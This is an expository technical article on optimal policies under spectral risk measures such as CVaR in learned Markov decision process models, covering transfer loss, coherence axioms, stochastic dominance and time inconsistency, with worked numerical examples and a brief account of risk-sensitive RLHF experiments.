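# Optimal policies under spectral risk measures in learned models of decision processes

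## Decision processes, returns and learned models

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment that responds partly at random. Operations researchers developed it in the 1950s, and it is now the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by collecting rewards. Most of the theory ranks policies, the rules an agent can follow to choose its actions, by the average total reward they earn. A policy with a high average can still lead to rare disasters, so an agent that has to avoid them needs a different criterion. Spectral risk measures are one family of such criteria. They average the possible total rewards, giving more weight to the bad ones. The agent usually does not know the process it is acting in either, so it estimates a model from data and looks for the best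 policy in that model. The central question of the subject is whether that policy is also the best, or nearly the best, in the real process.

### States, actions and returns

A finite Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward, which may be random, and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

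*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) contains a small example that will be useful below. It has three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. From the start, one action leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state with probability 1 − p, and the other action swaps these probabilities. The agent earns 1 on leaving the good state and 0 otherwise. Both the good and the bad state lead straight back to the start.

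A general policy assigns probabilities over actions to every possible history of states and actions. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 243 million possible histories after five steps. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and the same process has only 59,049 stationary policies that pick one fixed action in each state.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run of a policy:

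G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Discounting gives earlier rewards more weight and keeps the infinite sum of bounded rewards finite. If every reward has absolute value at most R_max, then every return has absolute value at most R_max/(1 − γ).

Two runs of the same policy from the same state usually produce different returns, because the transitions, the rewards and sometimes the policy itself are random. The return distribution is the probability distribution of G for a given policy and starting state. It can be described by its quantile function F⁻¹(u). For a continuous distribution, F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a fraction u of the returns falls. In general, it is the smallest z for which the probability of a return of at most z is at least u. The median is F⁻¹(0.5), and F⁻¹(0.05) is the threshold for the worst 5 percent of runs. The mean is the average of F⁻¹(u) over all u from 0 to 1,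 and a spectral risk measure replaces this with a weighted average.

The return distribution describes chance within the process. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) stress in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that it does not measure the agent's uncertainty about what the process is. Returns would still vary if the agent knew every transition probability exactly. An agent that has only estimated these probabilities is also uncertain about their true values.

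### Why the mean is easy

Bellemare (2023), in the lecture *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, quotes the mathematician Richard Bellman, who in 1957 called it fairly unanimously accepted to value a policy by "some average of the possible outcomes". The convention has a great mathematical advantage. Write V(s) for the expected return of a fixed stationary policy from state s. Then

V(s) = E[R + γV(S′)],

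where R is the next reward and S′ the next state. This is the Bellman equation. It replaces an average over infinitely long runs with an average over a single step. In the three-state example, let q be the probability that the policy reaches the good state from the start. The equation gives V(good) = 1 + γV(start) and V(bad) = γV(start), and solving for the start gives V(start) = γq/(1 − γ²). With γ = ½ and p = 0.8, always taking the first action is worth about 0.53 and always taking the second about 0.13.

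For the best achievable expected return V*, the equation acquires a maximum:

V*(s) = max over a of E[R + γV*(S′) | s, a].

Plugging two different guesses for V* into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses. A map with this property is called a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. Value iteration finds this point by starting from an arbitrary guess and applying the map repeatedly. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives an error of at most γᵏ/(1 − γ) after k rounds. With γ = 0.9, a hundred rounds bring the error below 0.0003, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10. In every state, the agent then picks an action that attains the maximum.

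That last step produces a stationary policy, which ignores the agent's history but loses nothing by doing so when the goal is to maximize the mean return. Suppose the agent reaches state s at step t, having collected discounted rewards c. Its final return will be c + γᵗ × (the return from step t onward), so its mean final return is c plus γᵗ times the mean return from step t onward. Because c and the positive factor γᵗ are the same for every continuation, they don't affect which one has the highest mean.

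Grand-Clément's proof makes this precise. Suppose an agent follows any policy, even one that uses the full history, for one step from s and then receives the value V* of the next state. Its expected return is an average over actions, so it cannot exceed the maximum over actions, which is V*(s). The same bound holds when the agent follows the policy for more steps before receiving V*. As the number of steps grows, the power of γ multiplying the final V* term shrinks that term to zero, so the policy's own expected return is at most V*(s). The stationary policy that attains the maximum in every state has expected return exactly V*(s) from every starting state s.

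The same result can also be derived from state-action frequencies. A policy's frequency for state s and action a is the sum, over all steps, of the discounted probability of being in s and taking a. The expected return is linear in these frequencies, since it is the sum over all state-action pairs of the frequency times the expected reward. For every history-dependent policy, there is a stationary policy with the same frequencies and therefore the same expected return. However, the frequencies leave out how rewards cluster within single runs, which matters to a risk-averse agent.

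### The distributional Bellman equation

The recursion survives if one drops the expectation. The return from a state is the first reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so

G(s) has the same distribution as R + γG(S′).

This is the distributional Bellman equation. It equates two distributions, not two numbers observed on one run. To build the return distribution at s, we scale the return distribution of each possible next state by γ, shift it by the reward, and mix the results according to the probabilities of the rewards and transitions.

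Operations researchers studied such equations from the 1970s on. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010), in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the version for probability densities, using the equation's present name. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proved that the equation has exactly one solution for a fixed policy, again by a contraction. The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between two quantile functions, the integral of |F⁻¹(u) − H⁻¹(u)| over u from 0 to 1. One application of the equation shrinks the largest such distance over all states and actions by the factor γ. Other familiar distances, such as total variation, do not shrink in this way. The result does not extend to the search for a best policy. If the agent keeps switching to whichever action has the highest mean, the contraction fails, since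 policies with equal means can have quite different return distributions.

The simplest interesting case has one state and one action. At every step a fair coin pays +1 or −1, and the discount factor is ½:

G = ±1 ± ½ ± ¼ ± ⅛ ± …

The best possible run gives a return of 2 and the worst gives −2. After one flip the running total is −1 or 1. After two flips it is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, each with probability ¼. After n flips there are 2ⁿ equally likely totals, evenly spaced between −2 and 2, and they get closer together as n grows. The limit is the uniform distribution on [−2, 2], as the textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) shows.

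The distributional Bellman equation confirms this. If G is uniform on [−2, 2], then ½G is uniform on [−1, 1]. Adding 1 moves this to [0, 2], subtracting 1 moves it to [−2, 0], and an equal mixture of the two is uniform on [−2, 2] again. Since the equation has a unique solution, this is the return distribution.

The return has quantile function F⁻¹(u) = 4u − 2. Its mean is 0, the same as for an agent that receives nothing, but the mean over the worst tenth of runs is −1.8.

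The simple answer depends on the discount factor being ½. For a general factor λ, the distribution of such a sum is called a Bernoulli convolution, and Varjú (2016) surveys what is known about it in *Recent progress on Bernoulli convolutions*. When λ is below ½, the distribution sits on a Cantor set, which has gaps at every scale. Above ½, it has an ordinary density for almost every λ, but Paul Erdős proved that there are exceptions, including the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618. So even a single coin can give return distributions with no known simple form. Exact computation is also usually impractical because the number of possible returns can multiply at every round. If an action can lead to four states, each with a return distribution over m possible values, the new distribution may have 4m values. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) note in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional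 Reinforcement Learning* that practical methods therefore use approximations with finitely many parameters.

Policies with the same state-action frequencies can have different return distributions. Suppose the agent itself chooses between an action that pays +1 and one that pays −1. A history-dependent policy tosses a coin once and repeats the resulting action for ever, so its return is 2 or −2. A stationary policy tosses the coin afresh at every step, so its return is uniform on [−2, 2]. Both have the same frequencies and a mean return of 0, but the mean of the worst half of returns is −2 under the first and −1 under the second. Replacing a history-dependent policy with the stationary one that has the same frequencies therefore preserves the mean but can change the rest of the return distribution. Here the replacement helps a risk-averse agent, but it can also hurt. *Distributional Model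 Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) points out that, for a general risk measure, some history-dependent policies do better than every stationary one.

### Learning a model and planning in it

The discussion so far has assumed that the transition probabilities and reward distributions are known. In reinforcement learning, the agent sees only samples, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. A learned model is an estimate of the transition probabilities and reward distributions. Together with the original states, actions and discount factor, it forms another Markov decision process, in which a policy's return distribution may differ from the true one.

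The classical way to fit a model is maximum likelihood. One fixes a class of candidate models and selects the candidate under which the observed data are most probable. When the states are few enough for each transition to have its own parameter, the answer is a tally. Let N(s, a, s′) be the number of times that action a in state s led to s′. The logarithm of the data's probability is the sum of N(s, a, s′) × log P(s′ | s, a). Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another, and the sum peaks where the probabilities are proportional to the counts:

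estimated P(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a),

with N(s, a) the number of times the agent tried a in s. If ten tries led seven times to the good state, the estimate is 0.7. For large problems the candidates are usually neural networks, and the fitting adjusts their parameters step by step to raise the same logarithm.

A model fitted by counting outcomes is least reliable for rare events. An outcome with probability 1 in 100 does not appear in 100 tries about 37 percent of the time, and the fitted model then assigns it zero probability. If the outcome is bad, the model's lower quantiles will be too high. More data corrects this if the model class contains the true model. Kastner and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic in general because it requires the model to capture everything about the environment. Researchers have responded by fitting only what matters for the decision. For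 instance, a value-equivalent model only has to give the correct expected return for every stationary policy.

Planning means computing a good policy from the model, for example by value iteration with the estimated probabilities. An agent can also learn by trial, without a model. In Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, the agent keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. After every real step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Belomestny and colleagues describe the split between the two approaches as one of the basic divisions of the field, though many systems combine them by training a policy on both real and simulated steps.

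A risk-averse agent that learns by trial has to incur bad returns to learn about them, and only one run in a hundred falls in the worst 1 percent. With a model, the agent can simulate as many runs as its computer allows, from any state, and it can plan again without new data if its attitude to risk changes. But simulated runs cannot correct the model's errors. An agent that tries an overrated policy in the real process will get worse returns than it expected, whereas a planner sees only the returns the model predicts. Because the planner searches for the policy with the best score, it tends to choose policies whose returns the model overstates.

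### Transfer loss

To measure the damage, let ρ be the chosen risk measure, π* a policy that is optimal for ρ in the true environment, and π̃ a policy that is optimal for ρ in the learned model. The transfer loss from state s is

ρ(return distribution of π* from s) − ρ(return distribution of π̃ from s),

with both distributions taken in the true environment. The model's only role is to select π̃. Kastner and colleagues use this same gap to measure how badly planning in a model can go wrong.

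A model can be inaccurate and still have no transfer loss. In the three-state example, suppose γ = ½, the true p is 0.8 and ρ is the ordinary mean. An agent that knows the two actions mirror each other and estimates p at 0.7 will predict a value of about 0.47 for the first action, when the true value is 0.53. It still picks the first action, so the loss is zero, as it is for any estimate above ½. With any estimate below ½, whether 0.49 or 0.01, the agent picks the wrong action and loses 0.4. If the agent estimates p from ten tries from the start, the probability of an estimate below ½ is about 0.6 percent. The size of the error affects the loss here only through whether it changes the ranking of policies.

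Transfer loss applies to the finished policy, whereas regret, the more common measure in reinforcement learning, adds up the losses an agent incurs while it is still learning. Transfer loss also depends on which policies are included in the comparison. For the mean return, stationary policies are enough, so including others makes no difference. Under other risk measures, a planner restricted to stationary policies may have no transfer loss against the best stationary policy and still do worse than a policy that takes account of the rewards it has already collected.

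## Choosing the weights on good and bad outcomes

Transfer loss depends on the risk measure ρ, so a designer has to fix ρ before asking whether a model's best policy is good enough. A spectral risk measure averages the quantiles of the return Z with unequal weights:

ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) φ(u) du.

The weighting function φ is called the spectrum. Acerbi (2001) introduced spectral risk measures for financial portfolios in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*. Many later authors apply them to losses or costs, where high numbers are bad, so their weights rise with u, whereas weights for returns fall.

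Suppose a policy has five equally likely returns: −10, 0, 2, 4 and 9. Each occupies a fifth of the interval from 0 to 1, starting with the worst, and its weight is the area under φ over that fifth. Take φ(u) = 2(1 − u), a straight line falling from 2 to 0. The area up to u is 2u − u², so the worst fifth gets 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.36, and the others get 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. The value is

0.36 × (−10) + 0.28 × 0 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.12 × 4 + 0.04 × 9 = −2.36.

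The mean of the same returns is 1, and their CVaR at 0.2, the mean of the worst fifth, is −10. An agent that uses this spectrum would prefer any guaranteed return above −2.36 to the policy.

For a sample of N returns, Acerbi suggests a shortcut of evaluating φ at 1/N, 2/N and so on, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. With five returns, this gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and a value of −3.2. The discrepancy vanishes as N grows, but using the areas is safer when there are few outcomes.

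### The conditions on the spectrum

A spectrum φ must be non-negative, have integral 1 and never increase. If φ were negative over some range of quantiles, raising the returns in that range would lower the score. Because the integral is 1, adding 3 to every return adds 3 to ρ. Requiring that φ never increase makes the agent risk-averse and preserves the preference for diversification.

To see why, suppose a fair coin decides the returns of two projects. One pays 0 on heads and 10 on tails, and the other does the reverse. An equal split between them always pays 5. With a weight of 0.7 on the worse half of outcomes and 0.3 on the better half, each project alone scores 3 and the split scores 5. If the weights are reversed, so that φ rises, each project scores 7 and the split still scores 5. The agent then prefers either project alone to the split, which has the same mean and no risk.

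Acerbi's proof produces the same conflict for any φ that rises somewhere. It takes two returns that rise and fall together, then swaps one return's values on two equally likely outcomes, one on each side of the point where φ rises. The score of the sum is then lower than the sum of the scores by the difference between the swapped values times the difference between the two weights. In the coin example, the two whole projects together always pay 10, but their separate scores add up to 14, a shortfall of 10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 4.

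### Common spectra

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, list the spectra in common use. Applied to the five returns, the main ones give very different values:

| Spectrum | φ(u) | Weights on the fifths, worst first | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 1/α up to α, then 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −10 |
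| Mean-CVaR, half of each | 3 up to 0.2, then 0.5 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −4.5 |
| Exponential, λ = 5 | λe^(−λu)/(1 − e^(−λ)) | 0.64, 0.23, 0.09, 0.03, 0.01 | −5.96 |
| Dual-power, ν = 2 | ν(1 − u)^(ν−1) | 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12, 0.04 | −2.36 |

CVaR has a single parameter with a plain meaning, and a theoretical argument also supports it. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that CVaR at α is the least pessimistic measure that never exceeds the α-quantile, depends only on the return distribution and satisfies the axioms below. However, CVaR gives equal weight to all returns inside the tail. Dowd and Cotter (2011), in *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function*, object that an agent using it is risk-neutral between bad and terrible tail outcomes.

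The exponential spectrum falls smoothly and puts some weight on every quantile. For standard normal returns, Dowd and Cotter computed values equivalent to −0.28 at λ = 1, −1.08 at λ = 5 and −1.95 at λ = 25, so a higher λ reliably means more caution. The dual-power spectrum has the most concrete interpretation. For a whole number ν, its value is the expected worst return in ν independent runs. In the example, the probability that at least one of two runs returns −10 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is the weight the spectrum puts on −10 when ν = 2.

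A spectrum derived from a familiar utility function may not be a good one. Dowd and Cotter also tried to derive one from power utility, with the coefficient of relative risk aversion c between 0 and 1. On returns, their formula gives φ(u) = cu^(c−1), which meets all the conditions. But a higher c flattens the weights, which makes the agent less cautious. For standard normal returns, the value rises from −0.70 at c = 0.5 to −0.10 at c = 0.9. The family is sound, and insurers know it as the proportional hazard transform, but a higher c in it does not mean more risk aversion.

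### The axioms and what they exclude

In the late 1990s Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms for risk measures and called the measures that satisfy them coherent. For returns, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if Z pays at least as much as Y on every run, then ρ(Z) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a for any constant a.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hZ) = hρ(Z) for any h > 0.
- Superadditivity: ρ(Y + Z) ≥ ρ(Y) + ρ(Z), the diversification property. For losses the inequality turns round and its name is subadditivity.

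Acerbi proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when φ meets the three conditions above. Two more properties distinguish spectral measures from other coherent measures. Law invariance means that ρ depends only on the return distribution. Comonotone additivity means that ρ(Y + Z) = ρ(Y) + ρ(Z) when Y and Z always rise and fall together, since neither can then hedge the other. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) defines spectral measures by all six properties and applies them to vehicles avoiding obstacles.

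Value at risk, which for returns is the α-quantile, is not superadditive. Suppose two independent projects each return −10 with probability 4 percent and 1 otherwise. The 5 percent quantile of each is 1. The probability that at least one fails is 7.8 percent, so the 5 percent quantile of their sum is −9, which is less than 1 + 1. Each project's quantile would still be 1 if the bad return were −1,000. As a spectrum, value at risk puts all its weight at u = α and none on worse outcomes, which violates the requirement that weights never increase from worse to better outcomes.

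Mean minus variance fails monotonicity. A gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability has mean 5 and variance 25, so it scores −20. A certain return of 0 scores 0, so the agent turns down a gamble that can never leave it worse off.

CVaR needs a careful definition when returns are discrete. At α = 0.3, the worst 30 percent of the five-return example includes all of the probability on −10 and half of the probability on 0, so CVaR is −6.67. The mean of all returns at or below the 0.3 quantile is −5. Some authors call this conditional mean CVaR, but Acerbi notes that it is not coherent in general.

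The axiom most open to dispute is positive homogeneity, under which doubling every outcome of a gamble doubles its value. Exponential utility violates this axiom. It values a gamble Z at −(1/γ) ln E[e^(−γZ)] for some γ > 0. With γ = 1, a fair bet of ±1 is worth −0.43 and a fair bet of ±2 is worth −1.33, about three times as bad. A designer may want this, because doubling the stakes can more than double the harm. Every spectral measure satisfies the axiom, so none can behave this way alone, but one can first pass the return through a utility function and then apply the spectrum. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) describes this combination for costs.

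### Equivalent readings of the same number

Every spectral risk measure is a mixture of CVaRs. The area under the graph of φ can be divided into a pile of rectangular slabs, all starting at u = 0 and getting narrower towards the top. A slab of width α is a scaled copy of the CVaR spectrum at level α. In the five-return example, the CVaRs at levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are −10, −5, −2.67, −1 and 1. The slabs that make up the dual-power weights give them shares of 0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.20, and the weighted average is again −2.36. For a smooth spectrum, level α has density −αφ′(α) in the mixture, and the plain mean has an additional share of φ(1). Kusuoka proved that, under a technical continuity condition, a coherent measure is a single mixture of CVaRs exactly when it is law invariant and comonotone additive.

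The same number is also a worst-case mean, the lowest that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of a policy's outcomes within set limits. For CVaR at level α, the adversary may multiply any probability by up to 1/α. The mean is lowest when the worst fraction α of outcomes gets the full increase and the rest get probability zero. For φ(u) = 2(1 − u) and the five returns, the adversary may assign the probabilities 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04 in any order, or use any average of such assignments. Whenever a better outcome has a larger probability than a worse one, swapping the two probabilities lowers the mean, so the worst assignment gives 0.36 to −10 and the remaining probabilities, in decreasing order, to increasingly higher returns. *On Kusuoka representation of law invariant risk measures* connects this with the mixture reading by showing that a law-invariant coherent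 measure is a single mixture of CVaRs exactly when one element generates the adversary's whole set of options.

The adversary can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most φ(0), so a probability of zero stays at zero. If a learned model gives a disaster probability zero, the disaster does not affect the score, even under an extremely cautious spectrum.

A further reading uses utility functions. For CVaR,

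CVaR at α of Z = max over b of { b + (1/α) E[min(Z − b, 0)] },

and the maximum occurs at the α-quantile. The expression in braces is the expected value of a concave function of the return: a straight slope of 1/α up to b, then flat. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, state the general version for any bounded spectrum:

ρ(Z) = max over concave h of { E[h(Z)] + ∫₀¹ ĥ(φ(u)) du }, where ĥ(y) = min over x of (xy − h(x)).

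The definition of ĥ implies that h(x) + ĥ(y) ≤ xy for every x and y. Setting x = F⁻¹(u) and y = φ(u) and integrating over u shows that the expression in braces is at most ρ(Z) for every h. The function that attains this maximum has slope φ(F(z)) at return z, and adding a suitable constant to it makes the second term in the braces zero. In the example, its slope is 1.6 between −10 and 0, then 1.2, 0.8, and 0.4 between 4 and 9. It assigns the five returns the utilities −17.64, −1.64, 0.76, 2.36 and 4.36, which average −2.36.

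This best h depends on the return distribution, so it changes from policy to policy. A fixed utility function gives a return of 4 the same value whatever the other possible returns are, whereas a spectrum weights each return according to its rank among them. But for a fixed h, the expression in braces is an ordinary expectation plus a constant, and planning algorithms use this.

The formula also shows how randomisation differs from diversification. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two policies gets the whole return of one of them, so the other policy's return cannot offset a bad run. For each h, the expression in braces under the coin toss is the average of its values under the two policies. The maximum of an average cannot exceed the average of the maxima, so the coin toss never scores higher than the better policy.

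### Setting the strength of risk aversion

Acerbi found no financial argument for preferring one admissible spectrum over another and left the choice to the investor's taste. Some choices still have predictable drawbacks. In the example, CVaR at 0.2 stays at −10 if the best return rises from 9 to 900, or if the return of 0 falls to −9, because CVaR does not depend on returns above the chosen level. Moghimi and Ku consider this one of CVaR's major drawbacks, and it can also stall training.

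Mixing in the mean fixes this by making every improvement count. With the half-and-half mixture, raising the worst return by 1 adds 0.6 to the objective, and raising any other return by 1 adds 0.1. Lowering the worst return by 1 therefore improves the objective if the best return rises by more than 6. Any spectrum that is positive everywhere allows such trades, so a designer who wants an absolute limit on bad outcomes has to impose it separately.

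*Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) compares the strength of different spectra by finding the CVaR level that matches each one. The matching level depends on the distribution of returns. Suppose a designer values returns spread evenly between 0 and 100 the same as a certain 30. CVaR at level α gives these returns a value of 50α, so α = 0.6 fits the designer's answer. The answer also fits an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.2, which gives 25 + 5, and the dual-power spectrum at ν ≈ 2.33, which gives 100/(ν + 1).

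These three spectra no longer match the same CVaR level when bad returns have a longer tail. If the tail falls off exponentially, the matching levels are 0.60 for CVaR itself, 0.54 for the dual-power spectrum and 0.45 for the mixture. A second question about such returns can therefore distinguish families that the first could not. Van Beesten proposes calibrating a spectrum by asking for judgments about returns with different tails. For the answers to be consistent with a single spectrum, the matching level must not rise as the tail gets heavier.

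### Ranking policies without a single spectrum

A designer can sometimes rank two policies without choosing a spectrum. A return Z dominates a return Y in the second order if, for every x, the area under Z's cumulative distribution function up to x is no larger than the area under Y's. Equivalently, the CVaR of Z is at least as high as that of Y at every level. Every spectral risk measure is a mixture of CVaRs, so Z then scores at least as high as Y under every spectrum. Conversely, if Z scores at least as high as Y under every spectrum, then Z dominates Y, because each CVaR is itself a spectral risk measure.

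Call the policy from the running example A, and compare it with two others, each with five equally likely returns:

| Policy | Returns | Mean | CVaR at 0.2 | CVaR at 0.4 | Dual-power, ν = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10, 0, 2, 4, 9 | 1 | −10 | −5 | −2.36 |
| B | −7, −2, 2, 4, 8 | 1 | −7 | −4.5 | −1.88 |
| C | −3, −3, −1, 0, 2 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −2.04 |

B dominates A, even though B's second-worst return is lower. A does not rank above B under any spectrum, so the designer can discard A. Neither B nor C dominates the other. C has the better tail, but B has the better mean and a slightly better dual-power score. On the equally weighted mixture of the mean and CVaR at 0.2, C scores −2 and B scores −3, so C ranks higher.

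*Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds policies on this comparison to avoid choosing a risk level. Dominance is only a partial order, however, so there may be no policy that dominates all the others, as *Beyond Expectations* (2024) points out. Dominance can rule out some candidates, but choosing among policies like B and C still requires a spectrum or some other rule.

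First-order dominance is stricter. It requires every quantile of Z to be at least as high as the same quantile of Y. Any non-negative weighting of the quantiles then rates Z at least as high as Y, even if the weights rise toward the higher quantiles. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use first-order dominance to make language models less harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences between answers. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, adds a separately learned cost for harmful answers and limits its average. Chittepu and colleagues instead compare each quantile of the cost with the same quantile for a reference model.

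The improvement in a spectral risk measure equals the weighted sum of cost reductions at the quantiles where the new model is better, minus the weighted sum of cost increases where it is worse, using the measure's own weights. If there are no increases, the new model dominates the reference and does at least as well under every spectrum. The training constraint only requires the weighted sum of reductions to exceed a threshold, so it guarantees a better spectral score only if the weighted sum of increases stays below that threshold.

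The experiments fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model, with three runs for each choice of weights. The learned cost model classified 97 percent of answers as safe with CVaR weights and 96 percent with exponential weights, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 92 percent for uniform weights. The same cost model supplied the training signal, so these figures partly measure success at the training task. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts where another language model judged the answers, exponential weights beat Safe RLHF on 28 percent of prompts and lost on 20 percent. Uniform weights won on 38 percent and lost on 40 percent. Results varied considerably between runs. CVaR weights won on 29 percent and lost on 25 percent, but that lead is not reliable because their results varied by 6 to 8 points.

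The CVaR version, which ignores everything outside the tail, did better than Safe RLHF in the worst cases, but it reduced the average cost by about 8 percent less, and its answers were less often the more helpful ones. The exponential version also did better than Safe RLHF under its own weighting, and it roughly matched Safe RLHF on average cost and helpfulness. The decreasing linear weighting 2(1 − u), applied here to harm as a negative return, brought no measurable gain over Safe RLHF, even by its own measure.

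## How risk aversion changes the best policy

An agent that maximizes the mean can ignore the rewards it has already collected, but under most spectral risk measures it has to take them into account, because a return's weight depends on its rank among all the returns the policy could produce.

First a fair coin gives −4 or 0. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays +3 or −1 with equal probability. Both results of the coin lead to the same state, so only the reward collected so far distinguishes them. The agent has four policies to choose from, leaving aside random choices:

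| Policy | Equally likely returns | Mean | CVaR at 0.75 | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gamble | −4, −4, 0, 0 | −2 | −2.67 | −4 |
| Gamble only after −4 | −5, −1, 0, 0 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| Gamble only after 0 | −4, −4, −1, 3 | −1.5 | −3 | −4 |
| Always gamble | −5, −1, −1, 3 | −1 | −2.33 | −3 |

The gamble has a mean of +1, so a risk-neutral agent always takes it. Under CVaR at 0.75, which is the mean of the worst three of the four returns, the best policy is to gamble after −4 and decline after 0.

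### Gambling when behind

Gambling after −4 changes only the worse half of the returns, lowering the worst quarter by 1 and raising the next quarter by 3. Gambling after 0 changes the third and fourth quarters in the same way. If a spectrum puts weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ on the quarters, from worst to best, the agent should gamble after −4 when 3w₂ > w₁ and after 0 when 3w₄ > w₃.

For CVaR, this makes never gambling optimal below level 1/3. Between 1/3 and 5/6, the agent should gamble when behind and decline when ahead, and above 5/6 it should always gamble. At levels up to 1/2, the choice in runs that began with 0 has no effect on the score, because the worst half of the returns all come from runs that began with −4. Between 1/3 and 1/2, always gambling therefore ties with gambling only when behind.

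No stationary policy is optimal at level 0.75. A stationary policy has to treat the two cases alike, so the best it can do is always gamble, for −2.33 against −2. Gambling at random doesn't help, since a random choice between two policies never scores higher than the better one. The optimal policy is reward-tracking: it depends on the current state, the reward collected so far and the discount reached so far. (The discount is constant here, but in general it determines how much later rewards can still change the total.)

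The utility reading of CVaR explains why the agent gambles when behind. The utility function bends at the 0.75-quantile of the best policy's returns, which is 0, so the agent minimizes its expected shortfall below 0. After −4, declining leaves a shortfall of 4, while gambling leaves 5 or 1, an average of 3. After 0, declining leaves no shortfall and gambling leaves an average of ½, so the agent declines. Every outcome still possible after −4 lies below the target of 0, where the utility function is a straight line, so the agent is risk-neutral there and takes the gamble for its positive mean.

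Bad luck can make the agent less averse to risk, but it doesn't make the agent chase losses or seek risk for its own sake. The utility function is concave, so the agent never prefers a gamble with a negative mean to a certain 0, however far behind it is.

In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, Bäuerle and Ott proved that the static CVaR problem reduces to an ordinary decision process with an extended state. Bäuerle and Glauner extended the result to spectral risk measures, and the algorithms that find reward-tracking policies build on it.

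How much the past matters depends on the shape of the spectrum as well as its strength. Under the dual-power spectrum with ν = 3, gambling only when behind is again best, at −3.19, against −3.25 for always gambling and −3.5 for never gambling. Under an exponential spectrum, each quarter's weight is e^(−λ/4) times the one before, so the two conditions for gambling coincide. The agent always gambles if λ is below about 4.39 and never gambles if it is above, so a stationary policy is optimal in this example.

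### Time inconsistency

Suppose the agent adopts the best plan for CVaR at 0.75 and the coin then gives 0. The plan tells it to decline. If the agent instead applies CVaR at 0.75 afresh to what remains, the gamble is worth

(½ × (−1) + ¼ × 3) / ¾ = 1/3,

which is better than 0. It drops the plan and gambles. After −4 it gambles too, so it ends up always gambling and its score from the start falls to −2.33. At each decision it chose what its risk measure rated highest, yet the result is worse than the plan by that same measure. This is time inconsistency: a policy that is optimal from the start need not be optimal later if the agent re-evaluates it with the same risk measure.

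A re-evaluating agent can also be too cautious. When it applies CVaR afresh, it takes the gamble only at levels above 2/3. At level 0.5, it therefore declines even when it is behind, and scores −4, while the best plan scores −3. It is too cautious after bad luck at levels between 1/3 and 2/3, and too bold after good luck at levels between 2/3 and 5/6.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) simulates a longer example on a grid. The agent starts in the top left corner. It receives +3 for leaving the grid on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling off the bottom. Every move risks a slip downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to slip. With CVaR at 0.18, the optimal plan from the start is to head right from every square, even in the bottom row. An agent that re-evaluates at every square also sets off to the right, but it turns back towards the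 left exit once it has slipped. Heading left would be optimal for an agent that started in the bottom row. But when the agent starts at the top, the runs that reach the bottom row are already among its worst, and continuing right raises their average.

Re-evaluation of this kind was a standard way to add risk aversion to distributional reinforcement learning, which learns a return distribution for each action and can score the action by the CVaR of that distribution. Lim and Malik showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that the method can converge to a policy that is optimal neither for CVaR of the whole return nor for CVaR applied recursively.

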